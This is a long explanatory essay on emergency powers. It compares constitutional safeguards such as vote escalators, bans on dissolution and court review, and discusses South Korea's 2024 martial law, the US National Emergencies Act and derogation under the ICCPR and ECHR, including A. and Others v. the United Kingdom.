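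Trinidad and Tobago has a similar rule. A simple majority can extend an emergency for up to six months in all, after which three fifths of the members must agree. In May 2021 a government with 22 of the 41 seats in the lower house declared an emergency over COVID-19. It ended the emergency that November, shortly before it would have needed opposition votes to extend it. It might have done so anyway, so this is only weak evidence that the rule worked.

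Votes in other countries show roughly where the escalator would have made a difference. In Bolivia, 63 per cent of the members present supported the September 2026 extension, enough for Ackerman's 60 per cent stage but not for the next. In Turkey, the governing party and its nationalist ally held about 65 per cent of the seats, so without other parties' votes the escalator would have ended the emergency by December 2016, months before the referendum. It would have made no difference in El Salvador, where 57 of the 60 deputies voted for the latest extension.

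Fear can produce majorities as large as El Salvador's for a time. Days after the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly extended a state of emergency by 551 votes to six. In May 2016 it renewed the emergency by only 46 votes to 20, with most of its 577 members absent. An escalator, which raises the majority needed for later renewals, would have let this one pass at 60 per cent of votes cast. The renewal would have failed if the escalator counted all members, as South Africa's does, although the government would then presumably have worked harder to get members to attend.

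### Protecting parliament, the constitution and elections

Rules that give parliament a vote on emergency powers are useless if the ruler can dissolve parliament. Germany's 1919 constitution let the president dissolve the parliament that could cancel his emergency decrees. The present constitution forbids dissolving the Bundestag during a state of defence. Spain bars dissolving its lower house during an emergency, and both Spain and Bolivia bar starting any constitutional reform during one.

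A ban on constitutional amendment during an emergency can also turn the government's allies against the emergency, because it blocks amendments they want. In February 2018 President Michel Temer of Brazil put an army general in charge of public security in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments during such a federal intervention, so Temer's pension reform, which needed one, stalled in Congress. He probably lacked the votes for it anyway, and the ban may have given him a convenient excuse. Bolivia's ban, which the party leaders there cited, seems to have had more effect.

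Such rules can also backfire. To stop rulers from winning elections under emergency rule, Poland's constitution forbids elections during a formal emergency and for 90 days afterwards. In spring 2020 the governing party wanted to hold the presidential election in May, while its candidate, Duda, was ahead. It declined to declare any emergency over COVID-19 and imposed the lockdown under ordinary health law, without the constitutional safeguards that a declaration brings.

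### Judges

Judicial review is meant to catch emergencies declared without basis and measures that exceed the law. Ackerman doubts that judges will do this while the public is frightened. His main example is *Korematsu* (1944), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He would give judges narrower work, such as enforcing the deadlines and voting rules and protecting detainees from mistreatment.

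Courts are also slow. In February 2022 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, invoked the Emergencies Act against protesters who had occupied the centre of Ottawa, and the House of Commons approved this by 185 votes to 151. The emergency lasted nine days. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that invoking the Act had been unreasonable, which was too late to help anyone whose bank account the government had frozen. The judgment may still make the next prime minister more careful.

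### What the comparisons find

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* scores constitutions on six points. Three measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must consent, and what grounds are allowed. The other three cover the powers the leader gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, or seizing property and censoring the press.

*Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) reports two earlier findings. Countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declare emergencies more often than countries with them, and after natural disasters leaders are more likely to declare an emergency when doing so has few drawbacks for them. So writing emergency powers into a constitution need not encourage their use, but making them easy to invoke may. Law is only part of the explanation. Of the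 180 states the paper compared, 101 declared an emergency over COVID-19 in the first half of 2020, nearly all within about a month. The paper found that neighbouring countries' actions and a state's level of democracy helped explain the pattern, while pandemic preparedness explained less.

Like Peltz, the two economists used natural disasters as a test, in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They compared the number of people killed with the number affected, and allowed for income, population and type of government. More people died where the constitution gave the leader greater powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. In those countries severe disasters also brought more violations of basic rights such as freedom from torture. On average, the difficulty of declaring an emergency made no clear difference to the death toll.

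This is good evidence against the claim that broad powers save lives. It is weaker evidence that they cause deaths, because the results were much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using the powers killed people, the harm should appear mainly when governments had activated them. The economists think the constitutional text affects what governments do even without a declaration. Countries that grant their leaders sweeping powers may also be worse governed in ways the figures do not measure.

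### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tested several of these safeguards in one night. Shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December, he declared martial law in a televised speech. He claimed there were "anti-state forces" within the opposition, as Regan, Seo and Bae reported in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly and had been cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. The constitution requires a cabinet meeting before martial law is declared, and Yoon's had lasted about five minutes.

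South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war or a similar national emergency. It lets the president restrict the press, public assembly and the powers of the courts, but not the powers of the National Assembly. He must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members, 151, asks him to.

At 11 p.m. a military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Police had already begun to block the Assembly's gates. They let members through for about half an hour, then shut the gates again at around 11.40. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over the fence. So did the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung. Lee broadcast his climb live and asked citizens to come to the building, and thousands did. Just before midnight helicopters began landing special forces soldiers in the grounds.

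At about 12.30 a.m. soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. Staff had piled furniture against the doors, and they sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Woo opened the session at about 12.50 but waited for the motion to be ready, while members shouted at him to hurry. Just after 1 a.m. all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to demand an end to martial law. Soldiers soon began to withdraw, but Yoon did not announce that he would lift martial law until about 4.30 a.m.

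The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December, when most of his party walked out and left the motion short of the 200 votes it needed. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. The Constitutional Court removed him unanimously on 4 April 2025, and in June voters elected Lee in his place.

On 19 February 2026 a Seoul criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. The judge found that he had used soldiers and police to try to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time, according to the Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). In a separate case, an appeals court sentenced him to seven years on 29 April for resisting arrest and bypassing a proper cabinet meeting, as Kim (2026) reported in *S. Korean court sentences ex-Pres.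 to 7 years*. The appeals court raised the five-year sentence a lower court had imposed in January and reversed his partial acquittal over the meeting, according to WYSU (2026). By then Yoon had also appealed against the life sentence.

Yoon ignored the limit on when he could declare martial law, reduced the cabinet meeting to a formality, and let the army ban a parliament that the constitution protected. The safeguard that worked was the Assembly's power to end martial law by majority vote, without his consent. Members had to vote in person in the chamber. The motion passed with 39 votes to spare, so it would have failed if police had kept out another 40 supporters. The half hour when the gates were open, the members who climbed fences, the crowd and the barricades all mattered. So did the soldiers' reluctance, which the Constitutional Court acknowledged when it removed Yoon.

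### The US National Emergencies Act

The United States once had a similar safeguard. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency, which unlocks special powers in many other laws. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. The Act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and originally let it do so by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

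In a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot exercise legal power by votes that bypass the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, so a resolution to end an emergency now goes to the president, who can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house. Ackerman would make an emergency harder to continue as time passes, whereas American law makes it very hard for Congress to end one from the start if the president wants to keep it.

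Presidents came to renew emergencies routinely. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2026, along with more than forty others. For over forty years neither house of Congress voted on whether to end one. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, which Congress had refused to fund in full. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Joe Biden signed that resolution.

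The tariffs of 2025 put the Act under more strain. Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs in February and over the trade deficit in April, and used a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to tax imports from nearly every country. That law lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. No president had used it for tariffs before. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. But the House had already adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for such resolutions, so the deadline that would have forced a House vote never arrived.

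The U.S. Supreme Court stopped the tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. It held by six votes to three that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that the power to regulate does not ordinarily include the power to tax, and that Congress names tariffs expressly when it means to allow them. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that the rule that Congress must clearly authorise a president's most far-reaching measures applies to emergency laws too. Only two other justices joined that part, so it is not binding precedent.

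The Supreme Court's ruling against the tariffs was a limited safeguard. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in place until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). By then, importers had been paying some of them for about a year. The justices also decided only what the statute allows, not whether drugs or trade deficits were emergencies. Afterwards, Trump dropped the tariffs he had imposed on countries supplying oil to Cuba but kept the emergency in force, according to *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a tracker from the advocacy group Leadership Now Project.

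### Can law bind a ruler in a crisis?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that law mostly cannot restrain emergency power. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), which is about the United States, they argue that legislators in a crisis know less than the president, move more slowly and cannot write rules for events they did not foresee. Legislators therefore hand over broad powers, and judges defer for the same reasons. Posner and Vermeule treat the National Emergencies Act and similar laws of the 1970s as failures. They do not conclude that presidents are free to become tyrants, because they think politics still restrains them. Presidents need public support and have to persuade people that they can be trusted.

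The history of the National Emergencies Act is strong evidence for skeptics of written legal limits. Ackerman partly agrees with them, expecting written standards to fail unless somebody else shares the decision, because "lawyers are cheap" and a president can always hire good ones to stretch the words. He rejects a more radical suggestion from the legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials facing a grave crisis might do better to break the law openly and ask the public to approve afterwards. This would keep bad precedents out of the law, but Ackerman fears that officials who treated lawlessness as a virtue would stir up more panic to prolong it.

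South Korea is harder for Posner and Vermeule to explain. Yoon declared martial law even though he was deeply unpopular and his opponents had controlled the legislature since before he took office. Once the Assembly had voted to end martial law, soldiers and officials could point to a clear rule that required him to lift it. Politics decided how many people came to the Assembly and how hard the soldiers tried to stop the vote, but everyone knew from the constitution what the members had to do and how many votes they needed. It is unclear whether the rule changed the outcome, because the soldiers were already hesitating and might have gone home anyway.

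The tariff ruling is a weaker counterexample, because decades-old trade deficits are not the kind of crisis Posner and Vermeule had in mind. Still, Trump had made the tariffs central to his economic policy, and he lost them because of how the court interpreted one verb.

Relying on politics alone is difficult because emergency powers can weaken political checks too. Gandhi censored the press, and Erdoğan's police jailed the leaders of an opposition party before a referendum. In El Salvador, public opinion supports the emergency, so it does not protect the people the police detained by mistake. Posner and Vermeule could rely on elections partly because they were writing about the United States, where no president has used an emergency to cancel one.

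## When may a state suspend treaty rights, and which rights are exempt?

If the Salvadoran police detain someone by mistake, that person has some protection that does not depend on public opinion at home. El Salvador has promised the other parties to the ICCPR that it will not detain people arbitrarily, and it may suspend that promise only under the conditions in Article 4. Article 15 of the ECHR is very similar.

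Under both treaties, a state may suspend rights only in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and each measure must meet the test of strict necessity, meaning that it goes no further than the emergency strictly requires. The measure must also be consistent with the state's other duties under international law, and the government must notify the other parties. Article 4 also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially and forbids discrimination on certain grounds. Article 15 mentions neither condition, but both still apply to European states to some extent.

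### A threat to the life of the nation

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows derogation in "war or other public emergency", while Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not mention war, but the difference matters little. The European Court of Human Rights has never had to define war, because serious violence already counts as a public emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that an armed conflict justifies derogation only if and to the extent that it threatens the life of the nation.

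The usual definition of such a threat comes from *Lawless v. Ireland*, the European Court's first case. In July 1957, after the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had attacked targets in Northern Ireland from across the border, the Irish government brought into force a law that allowed detention without trial. It then held Gerard Lawless, who had belonged to the IRA, for five months without charge. In 1961 the Court found that his detention did not meet the ordinary rules on liberty, but that Ireland's derogation covered it. It defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that "affects the whole population" and threatens "the organised life of the community".

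The Court has accepted emergencies confined to one region, such as Northern Ireland, so it does not read "the whole population" literally. It also expects the danger to be actual or imminent, and so serious that the restrictions the Convention permits in normal times are plainly inadequate. The requirement of imminence comes partly from the French version of *Lawless*, which describes the danger as "exceptionnel et imminent". The English version has no equivalent of "imminent", as a comparison with the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l’article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l’homme* (2025) shows.

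The Siracusa Principles, which a group of international lawyers drew up in 1984 to interpret the ICCPR, are more specific. They are not binding, but the Committee referred to them when it wrote General Comment 29. Under the Principles, an emergency must threaten the physical safety of the population, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify, nor does unrest that poses no grave and imminent threat. A government also may not impose a measure merely because it fears a possible danger.

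In June 2026 Bolivia's President Paz could argue that blockades which kept food and medicine from people threatened their physical safety. By September his government mainly feared that large blockades might return, and under the Siracusa Principles that is probably too weak a reason to suspend rights. The *Lawless* definition would give Bolivia more room to argue, because it doesn't specify how serious or imminent the threat must be.

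### Official proclamation

Article 4 applies only to an emergency that the government has officially proclaimed. People learn from the proclamation that the ordinary limits on government have changed, and courts and parliament get a text and a date to check. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that a state must follow its own constitution when it proclaims an emergency. By that standard, President Yoon's martial law in South Korea could not have supported a derogation, because he disregarded the constitution's conditions for declaring it.

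Article 15 of the European Convention, unlike the ICCPR, does not require a state to officially proclaim an emergency. In Brannigan and McBride v. United Kingdom (1993), two men whom police had held under anti-terrorism law in Northern Ireland argued that the United Kingdom was also a party to the ICCPR, had never officially proclaimed an emergency, and was therefore breaching its other international duties. The European Court declined to say definitively what "officially proclaimed" means in the ICCPR, but it found no plausible basis for the argument. The Home Secretary had explained the derogation to the House of Commons, which the Court considered "well in keeping" with an official proclamation.

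So a minister's speech may be enough, since it is a public act for which members of parliament can hold the minister to account. In 1976, in a case about Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, the former European Commission of Human Rights had already held that Article 15 itself requires some formal and public act. In practice, the two treaties are closer on this point than their wording suggests, and a government cannot validly suspend rights in secret under either.

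### Strict necessity

Even in a real emergency, a state must justify how long the derogation lasts, how much of the country it covers and what it permits. Ecuador's decree of June 2026 lasted 60 days, covered ten provinces and suspended two rights. These limits do not prove that the decree was necessary, but they make it possible to ask whether covering another province or suspending a third right would have been necessary.

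The Committee requires a state to show that suspending a right is strictly necessary, and that each measure it takes under the suspension is too. Suppose Ecuador could validly suspend the rule against warrantless searches in Guayaquil. If soldiers then searched the same house three times without any reason to suspect the family, the government would still have to show that the emergency required those searches. The Committee concludes that no right in the Covenant becomes entirely inapplicable, even when a state has validly suspended it.

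The European Court likewise considers whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether the government used the measures for their stated purpose, and whether there were safeguards against abuse. In *Lawless* it accepted that ordinary criminal trials could not deal with the IRA, partly because witnesses were afraid to testify. Safeguards also counted in Ireland's favour. Parliament supervised the detentions, a special commission could review individual cases, and the government had said it would release anyone who promised to obey the law. Lawless himself was released after making that promise.

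The measure also has to fit the emergency that the state has notified. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France told the Council of Europe that it had declared an emergency to prevent further terrorist attacks. It then placed people under home curfew because it suspected they would take part in violence around that winter's climate summit. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the Court found that the government had not individually assessed the conduct of one of these people or shown convincingly that confining him was part of the fight against terrorism.

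Strict necessity also explains why the Committee thinks ordinary limitations are usually enough for protests and disasters. Many of the Covenant's rights contain their own exceptions. Article 12 lets a state restrict movement by law when necessary for public order or public health, and Article 21 has a similar clause on assembly. The ban on forced labour does not cover service required in a calamity, so a mayor can order residents to fill sandbags. If a government can already evacuate a flooded valley or reroute a violent march under these exceptions, the emergency does not strictly require it to suspend the right.

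Article 9 gives anyone held on a criminal charge the right to be brought promptly before a judge, with no exception for public order. A government that wants to delay that hearing for weeks therefore has to derogate from the article and defend the delay as an emergency measure.

The Committee's reasoning is easiest to accept for a short, local event. A lockdown that keeps a whole country indoors for months is harder to describe as an ordinary restriction on movement, which supports Alan Greene's case for declaring formal emergencies over COVID-19. But ordinary limitations must still be necessary and proportionate, and a government that derogates too readily may take more power than the crisis calls for. The Committee's reading of Article 4 is sound, but it depends on courts examining limitations strictly.

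### How temporary must it be?

The two systems differ most clearly on duration. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that derogating measures must be "of an exceptional and temporary nature", and that a state's main aim must be to return to normal. The European Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. It accepted the emergency in Northern Ireland in rulings of 1978, 1993 and 2001, and the August 2025 edition of its guide still recorded no such requirement.

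One argument for the Court's position is that Article 15 depends on a threat to the life of the nation, and some threats last for decades. If the Court stopped recognising an emergency after, say, five years, a state with a longer insurgency would have to abandon measures it still needed or openly break the treaty. The Court has instead required states to keep the need for emergency measures under constant review. In a Turkish case in 2020, it added that it would apply the strict necessity test more stringently as the danger declined.

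But this puts a heavy burden on judges. Rulers who want to keep emergency powers usually renew a temporary emergency, as El Salvador's Assembly does every month, instead of declaring a permanent one, and each renewal comes with fresh reasons. The Committee's rule at least makes the number of renewals a ground for suspicion. Under the Court's approach, someone has to show that the threat has shrunk, using evidence that the government largely controls.

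### Other international duties

Neither treaty allows a measure that conflicts with the state's other duties under international law, most obviously the laws of war. A state cannot use a derogation to justify taking hostages or punishing a whole village for what one resident did. The Committee pointed out that the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every state has ratified, has no derogation clause and also continues to apply during an emergency.

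Under this condition, European states must also respect the ICCPR's limits on derogation. The ECHR, for example, permits derogation from freedom of religion, but the ICCPR does not. A European government that suspended this freedom would breach the ICCPR, and Article 15 would not protect it. The condition also extends beyond human rights law. In 2024 the European Court held that Turkey could not rely on its derogation to justify detaining a judge of a United Nations tribunal who had diplomatic immunity.

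The European Court does not treat the Committee's criticism as proof that a state has breached the Covenant. In *Marshall v. the United Kingdom* (2001), a man detained in Northern Ireland relied on the Committee's view that the emergency provisions there were "excessive" and that the government should consider withdrawing its derogation. The Court found nothing in the Committee's remarks to show that the United Kingdom had breached the Covenant.

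### Discrimination

Article 4 of the Covenant forbids emergency measures that discriminate "solely" on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. This list is shorter than the one in Article 2, the Covenant's general ban on discrimination, which also covers political opinion, national origin, property, birth and "other status". The drafters probably left out national origin because states at war commonly intern enemy citizens.

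The omission of political opinion matters more for entrenchment. A decree that allowed police to detain only members of the main opposition party would not violate this clause, although it should fail the strict necessity test. The word "solely" leaves another gap, since a government may claim that it chose people partly by religion and partly by where they lived. The Committee has tried to narrow these gaps by holding that some elements of the right to non-discrimination can never be suspended, but it did not list them all.

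Article 15 of the ECHR does not list prohibited grounds of discrimination. But Article 14 bans discrimination in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights, including on grounds of political opinion, and a state that has not derogated from Article 14 remains bound by it. The European Court also treats unjustified discrimination as a sign that a measure was not strictly necessary. These rules can give stronger protection than the text of Article 4 of the ICCPR, as in the Court's 2009 ruling against Britain.

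### Notification

Notification is the duty to tell the other treaty parties what the state has suspended, why, and when the suspension ends. Under Article 4, the state must do this "immediately", through the UN Secretary-General, and must name the provisions it has derogated from. Under Article 15, it must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe "fully informed" of its measures and reasons, but the article sets no deadline and does not require it to name the provisions involved.

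In 1958, in a case Greece brought against the United Kingdom over its emergency measures in Cyprus, the European Commission of Human Rights held that a state must give notice of a suspension without avoidable delay, and that three months was too long. In *Lawless*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted as prompt enough a letter that Ireland sent to the Council of Europe twelve days after its detention powers came into force. States usually give notice by sending a letter with copies of the emergency laws. The Court has overlooked a failure to name the suspended articles where nobody in the case objected.

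A notice of derogation is meant to make the suspension of rights public and let other governments judge it. The European Commission of Human Rights held in 1983 that a state cannot rely on Article 15 of the European Convention without an official and public notice. Governments therefore have a practical reason to give notice, since without it they remain bound by the full Convention. The UN Human Rights Committee, by contrast, has emphasised that its power to examine an emergency does not depend on a notice. It also asks for a new notice each time a state extends an emergency, and complained in 2001 that many notices were too brief to be useful.

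### Rights that states may not suspend

Some treaty rights are non-derogable, meaning that a state may not suspend them in any emergency, even by a measure that is necessary and properly notified. The ICCPR and the ECHR have four such rights in common. The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most Latin American states, including Bolivia, Ecuador and El Salvador, has a much longer list in Article 27.

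| Right | ICCPR | ECHR | American Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Article 6 | Article 2, except deaths from lawful acts of war | Article 4 |
| Freedom from torture and ill-treatment | Article 7 | Article 3 | Article 5 |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Article 8(1) and (2) | Article 4(1) | Article 6 |
| No punishment under retroactive criminal law | Article 15 | Article 7 | Article 9 |
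| Recognition as a person before the law | Article 16 | Not listed | Article 3 |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Article 18 | Not listed | Article 12 |
| No prison for failing to fulfil a contract | Article 11 | Not listed | Not listed |
| No second trial for the same offence | Not listed | Protocol 7, for states that accept it | Not listed |
| Abolition of the death penalty | Second Optional Protocol, for states that accept it | Protocols 6 and 13, for states that accept them | Not listed |
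| Family, name, rights of the child, nationality | Not listed | Not listed | Articles 17 to 20 |
| Taking part in government, voting and standing for election | Not listed | Not listed | Article 23 |
| Court guarantees needed to protect the listed rights | Not listed | Not listed | Article 27 itself |

States can still limit some non-derogable rights. The ICCPR forbids derogation from freedom of religion, but it allows a state to limit public worship by law to protect health or public safety. A government can therefore close churches for some weeks in an epidemic, but it must justify the closure under the ordinary rule for limitations and cannot rely on its state of emergency. No state may limit freedom from torture, even in an emergency.

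The Committee also thinks some rights are on the lists because no emergency requires suspending them. A government fighting an insurgency, for example, does not need to jail people for breaking contracts, so it loses nothing by protecting them from this. A right's absence from the lists therefore does not make it unimportant, and the Committee insisted that states may not suspend unlisted rights "at will".

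### Fair trials and court review of detention

The ICCPR's list of rights that states may never suspend omits Article 9, on detention, and Article 14, on fair trials. In General Comment 29, the UN Human Rights Committee nevertheless concluded that states may never suspend the core of either. Only a court may convict someone of a crime, and courts must respect the presumption of innocence. A detained person must also always be able to ask a court to decide without delay whether the detention is lawful.

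The Committee gave two main arguments for these conclusions. First, the laws of war guarantee certain elements of a fair trial even during armed conflict, and the Committee saw no justification for dropping them in a lesser emergency. Second, some listed rights cannot be protected without a court. Freedom from torture is non-derogable, but police can torture a prisoner unnoticed if no court may ask where he is and why they are holding him. Similarly, because the right to life is non-derogable, a trial that may end in a death sentence must meet every fair-trial rule in the Covenant.

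The Committee did not claim that all of Articles 9 and 14 are beyond suspension. A state may still delay the moment when police must bring a suspect before a judge, if the emergency strictly requires it, but it may not stop the suspect from going to court himself. A government might fairly object that the Committee has rewritten Article 4's list, which protects seven provisions and omits these two. General Comments also do not bind states as treaty text does. But the argument from torture is hard to answer, and the American Convention's drafters accepted much the same point when they protected essential "judicial guarantees". In 1987 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that these include habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention in court.

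El Salvador's emergency lets police hold suspects for 15 days before a hearing, which the Committee's rule does not automatically forbid. The emergency also suspends the right to a defence, which is harder to reconcile with the rule because few detainees can challenge their detention without a lawyer. In 1976, during Indira Gandhi's emergency, India's Supreme Court ruled that detainees had no right to challenge their detention, which the Committee's rule would forbid.

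### The missing right to vote

Neither the ICCPR nor the ECHR exempts elections from suspension, though both exempt the ban on slavery. A ruler may therefore argue that an emergency requires him to postpone an election his opponents would win. Article 25 of the ICCPR guarantees the right to vote and to stand for office, but Article 4 does not list it among the rights that states may never suspend. The ECHR's right to free elections is in its first Protocol, and states may suspend that right too. It covers elections to the legislature but generally not presidential elections or referendums, so Turkey's 2017 referendum fell outside it.

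War can make elections hard to hold, which is a reason to leave them derogable. Ukrainian law forbids national elections under martial law, and the country did not hold those due in 2023 and 2024, when Russia occupied part of its territory and millions of voters had fled. Any such delay must still be strictly necessary. If an independent body examined the case, a president who postponed an election for a year because of riots in one city would have great difficulty meeting that test. Under Article 5 of the ICCPR, states also have no right to act with the aim of destroying the rights in the Covenant.

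The American Convention lists Article 23, on political rights, among those that states may not suspend. It is unclear whether briefly postponing an election in wartime would count as a suspension. The list also gives less protection than it seems to, because rulers who entrench themselves usually keep holding elections. Hitler held one five days after the Reichstag Fire Decree, and Erdoğan and Bukele both won re-election during an emergency. They suspended the opposition's liberty, privacy or freedom to organise, and the American Convention allows states to suspend all of these. To protect elections properly, the list would need to include some protection for the people who campaign in them.

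The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors it, held in a 1995 case against Chad that even a civil war did not excuse a state from its duties. The Charter is not necessarily stricter than the other treaties, though, because several of its rights apply only within the limits of national law. A government may therefore be able to restrict them without proclaiming an emergency or telling anyone.

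### A. and Others v. the United Kingdom

One British case went through nearly all of these steps. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government concluded that some foreign nationals in the country were supporting al-Qaeda. It could not deport many of them because they risked torture at home, and Article 3 of the ECHR forbids sending anyone to face torture. It also said the rules of evidence sometimes prevented it from prosecuting them. Article 5 allows a state to detain a foreigner while it is taking steps to deport him, but not when deportation has stalled.

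Parliament therefore passed a law in two weeks that let a minister certify a foreign national as a suspected international terrorist and detain him with no fixed end date. He could appeal to a special tribunal, and could get out of prison at any time by leaving the country. The power would lapse after fifteen months unless Parliament renewed it. The government used it on sixteen people, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). Eleven of them took their case to that court.

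As usual, the Court considered the derogation last. Two of the men soon left for Morocco and France, and the Court found that the authorities had genuinely been working to remove them while they were in prison. The other nine could not realistically be deported, so their detention broke the ordinary rule. The government argued that Article 5 let it balance a person's liberty against the public's safety. The Court rejected this because Article 5 lists every permitted reason for detention, so only a valid derogation could justify holding the nine.

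The men argued that there was no emergency because no attack was imminent, the threat had no foreseeable end, and no other European state had derogated. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had accepted by eight votes to one that an emergency existed. The dissenter, Lord Hoffmann, agreed that terrorists might kill many people, but he did not think they could destroy Britain's institutions or its existence as a civil community. He wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came "from laws such as these".

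The European Court sided with the majority. It noted that it had accepted earlier emergencies in which the state's institutions were in less danger than Hoffmann required, and it considered the London bombings of July 2005, which came after the government had derogated. Hoffmann's reading is the better safeguard against abuse, because few terrorist groups pose a threat grave enough to meet it. But it would have made the derogation in *Lawless* doubtful, since the IRA of 1957 was not close to destroying the Irish state.

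The government had no difficulty meeting the proclamation and notification requirements. It announced in its derogation order that a public emergency existed and notified the Council of Europe on 18 December 2001, a day before it detained the first of the men.

The derogation failed the test of strict necessity. The special tribunal had found that the threat came from British citizens as well as foreigners, and the government had not challenged that finding. Yet the law did not cover British suspects, while foreigners whom the government considered equally dangerous were held in high-security prisons. The law also let a suspected terrorist leave for France and plot there. The House of Lords concluded that the scheme did not rationally address the danger. Lord Bingham also pointed to a less restrictive alternative. When the tribunal released one of the men on bail, he had to wear an electronic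 tag, stay at home, telephone a security company five times a day and give up his computer and mobile phone. Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not prevent him from engaging in terrorism.

Unusually, the British government then asked the European Court to disagree with Britain's highest court. It argued that it was entitled to deal with the greater threat first, and that detaining British Muslims might help extremists to recruit. The Court replied that national judges share in the margin of appreciation, and that it would depart from their conclusion only if they had misapplied the law or been manifestly unreasonable. It found that they had done neither, and that the government had no evidence for its claim about recruitment. According to Inner Temple Library's *A and Others v United Kingdom (Application No 3455/05)* (2009), the Court ruled that the detentions discriminated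 unjustifiably between nationals and non-nationals.

The derogation failed because it discriminated by nationality. Article 15 does not mention discrimination, and Article 4 does not list nationality among its prohibited grounds. The judges relied mainly on the strict necessity requirement, supported by Article 14. Lord Bingham also relied on the condition that a derogation be consistent with the state's other international obligations, because he thought the scheme breached the ICCPR's general guarantee of equality before the law.

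One weakness of an argument from equality is that a government can satisfy it by detaining more people. The special tribunal saw "powerful arguments" for a derogation that covered British suspects too. In March 2005, Parliament instead replaced detention with control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects of any nationality. The orders were much less severe than prison but covered more people.

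The United Kingdom had suspended only the first paragraph of Article 5, so the fourth paragraph, on challenging a detention in court, remained in force. The tribunal had relied partly on evidence that the men and their own lawyers could not see. The European Court found that four of them had known too little of the case against them to answer it. It rejected the claim that open-ended detention was in itself inhuman treatment under Article 3, partly because the men could challenge it and the tribunal reviewed it regularly.

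Winning in the House of Lords did not free anyone at once, because British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down. Eight of the men stayed in detention until March 2005, nearly three months after the ruling. In 2009 the European Court awarded the nine between €1,700 and €3,900 each, about €100 per month of detention. It kept the sums low because the government had devised the scheme in a public emergency, while trying to avoid sending the men to countries where they might face torture.

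## How strictly have courts and monitors policed derogations?

In *A. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the British government's claim of an emergency and then ruled against its detentions. Most of the court's derogation cases have gone the same way. The judges rarely dispute that an emergency exists, but they look harder at how the government used its powers, usually several years afterwards.

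### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights explained its caution in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978). Each state is responsible for the life of its nation, so each must first decide for itself whether an emergency exists and how far to go in response. The Court thought national authorities were better placed than an international judge to decide both matters because they are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". It therefore leaves them a wide margin of appreciation, but that margin has limits and is accompanied by "European supervision".

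In principle, the European Court of Human Rights gives governments a wide margin of appreciation both on whether an emergency exists and on what measures it requires, but in practice it defers more on the first question. Its judges cannot easily check an intelligence service's estimate of how many bombers are at large, but they can find out whether a prisoner saw a lawyer. The weak point in the Court's reasoning is that the government with the best information about a threat may also have the most to gain from exaggerating it.

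### Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey

Ireland brought the 1978 case over Britain's response to the violence in Northern Ireland. From August 1971 the authorities there had interned suspects without trial. At first they interned almost only people they linked to the IRA, although loyalist groups were also killing people. Both governments accepted that there was an emergency. Ireland argued that internment had failed, since violence rose after it began, and that it discriminated against one side. The Court replied that choosing the wisest policy against terrorism was not its job, and it accepted that the IRA had been the greater threat at first. It also let Britain add safeguards gradually, reasoning that a state required to provide them all from the start would be defenceless.

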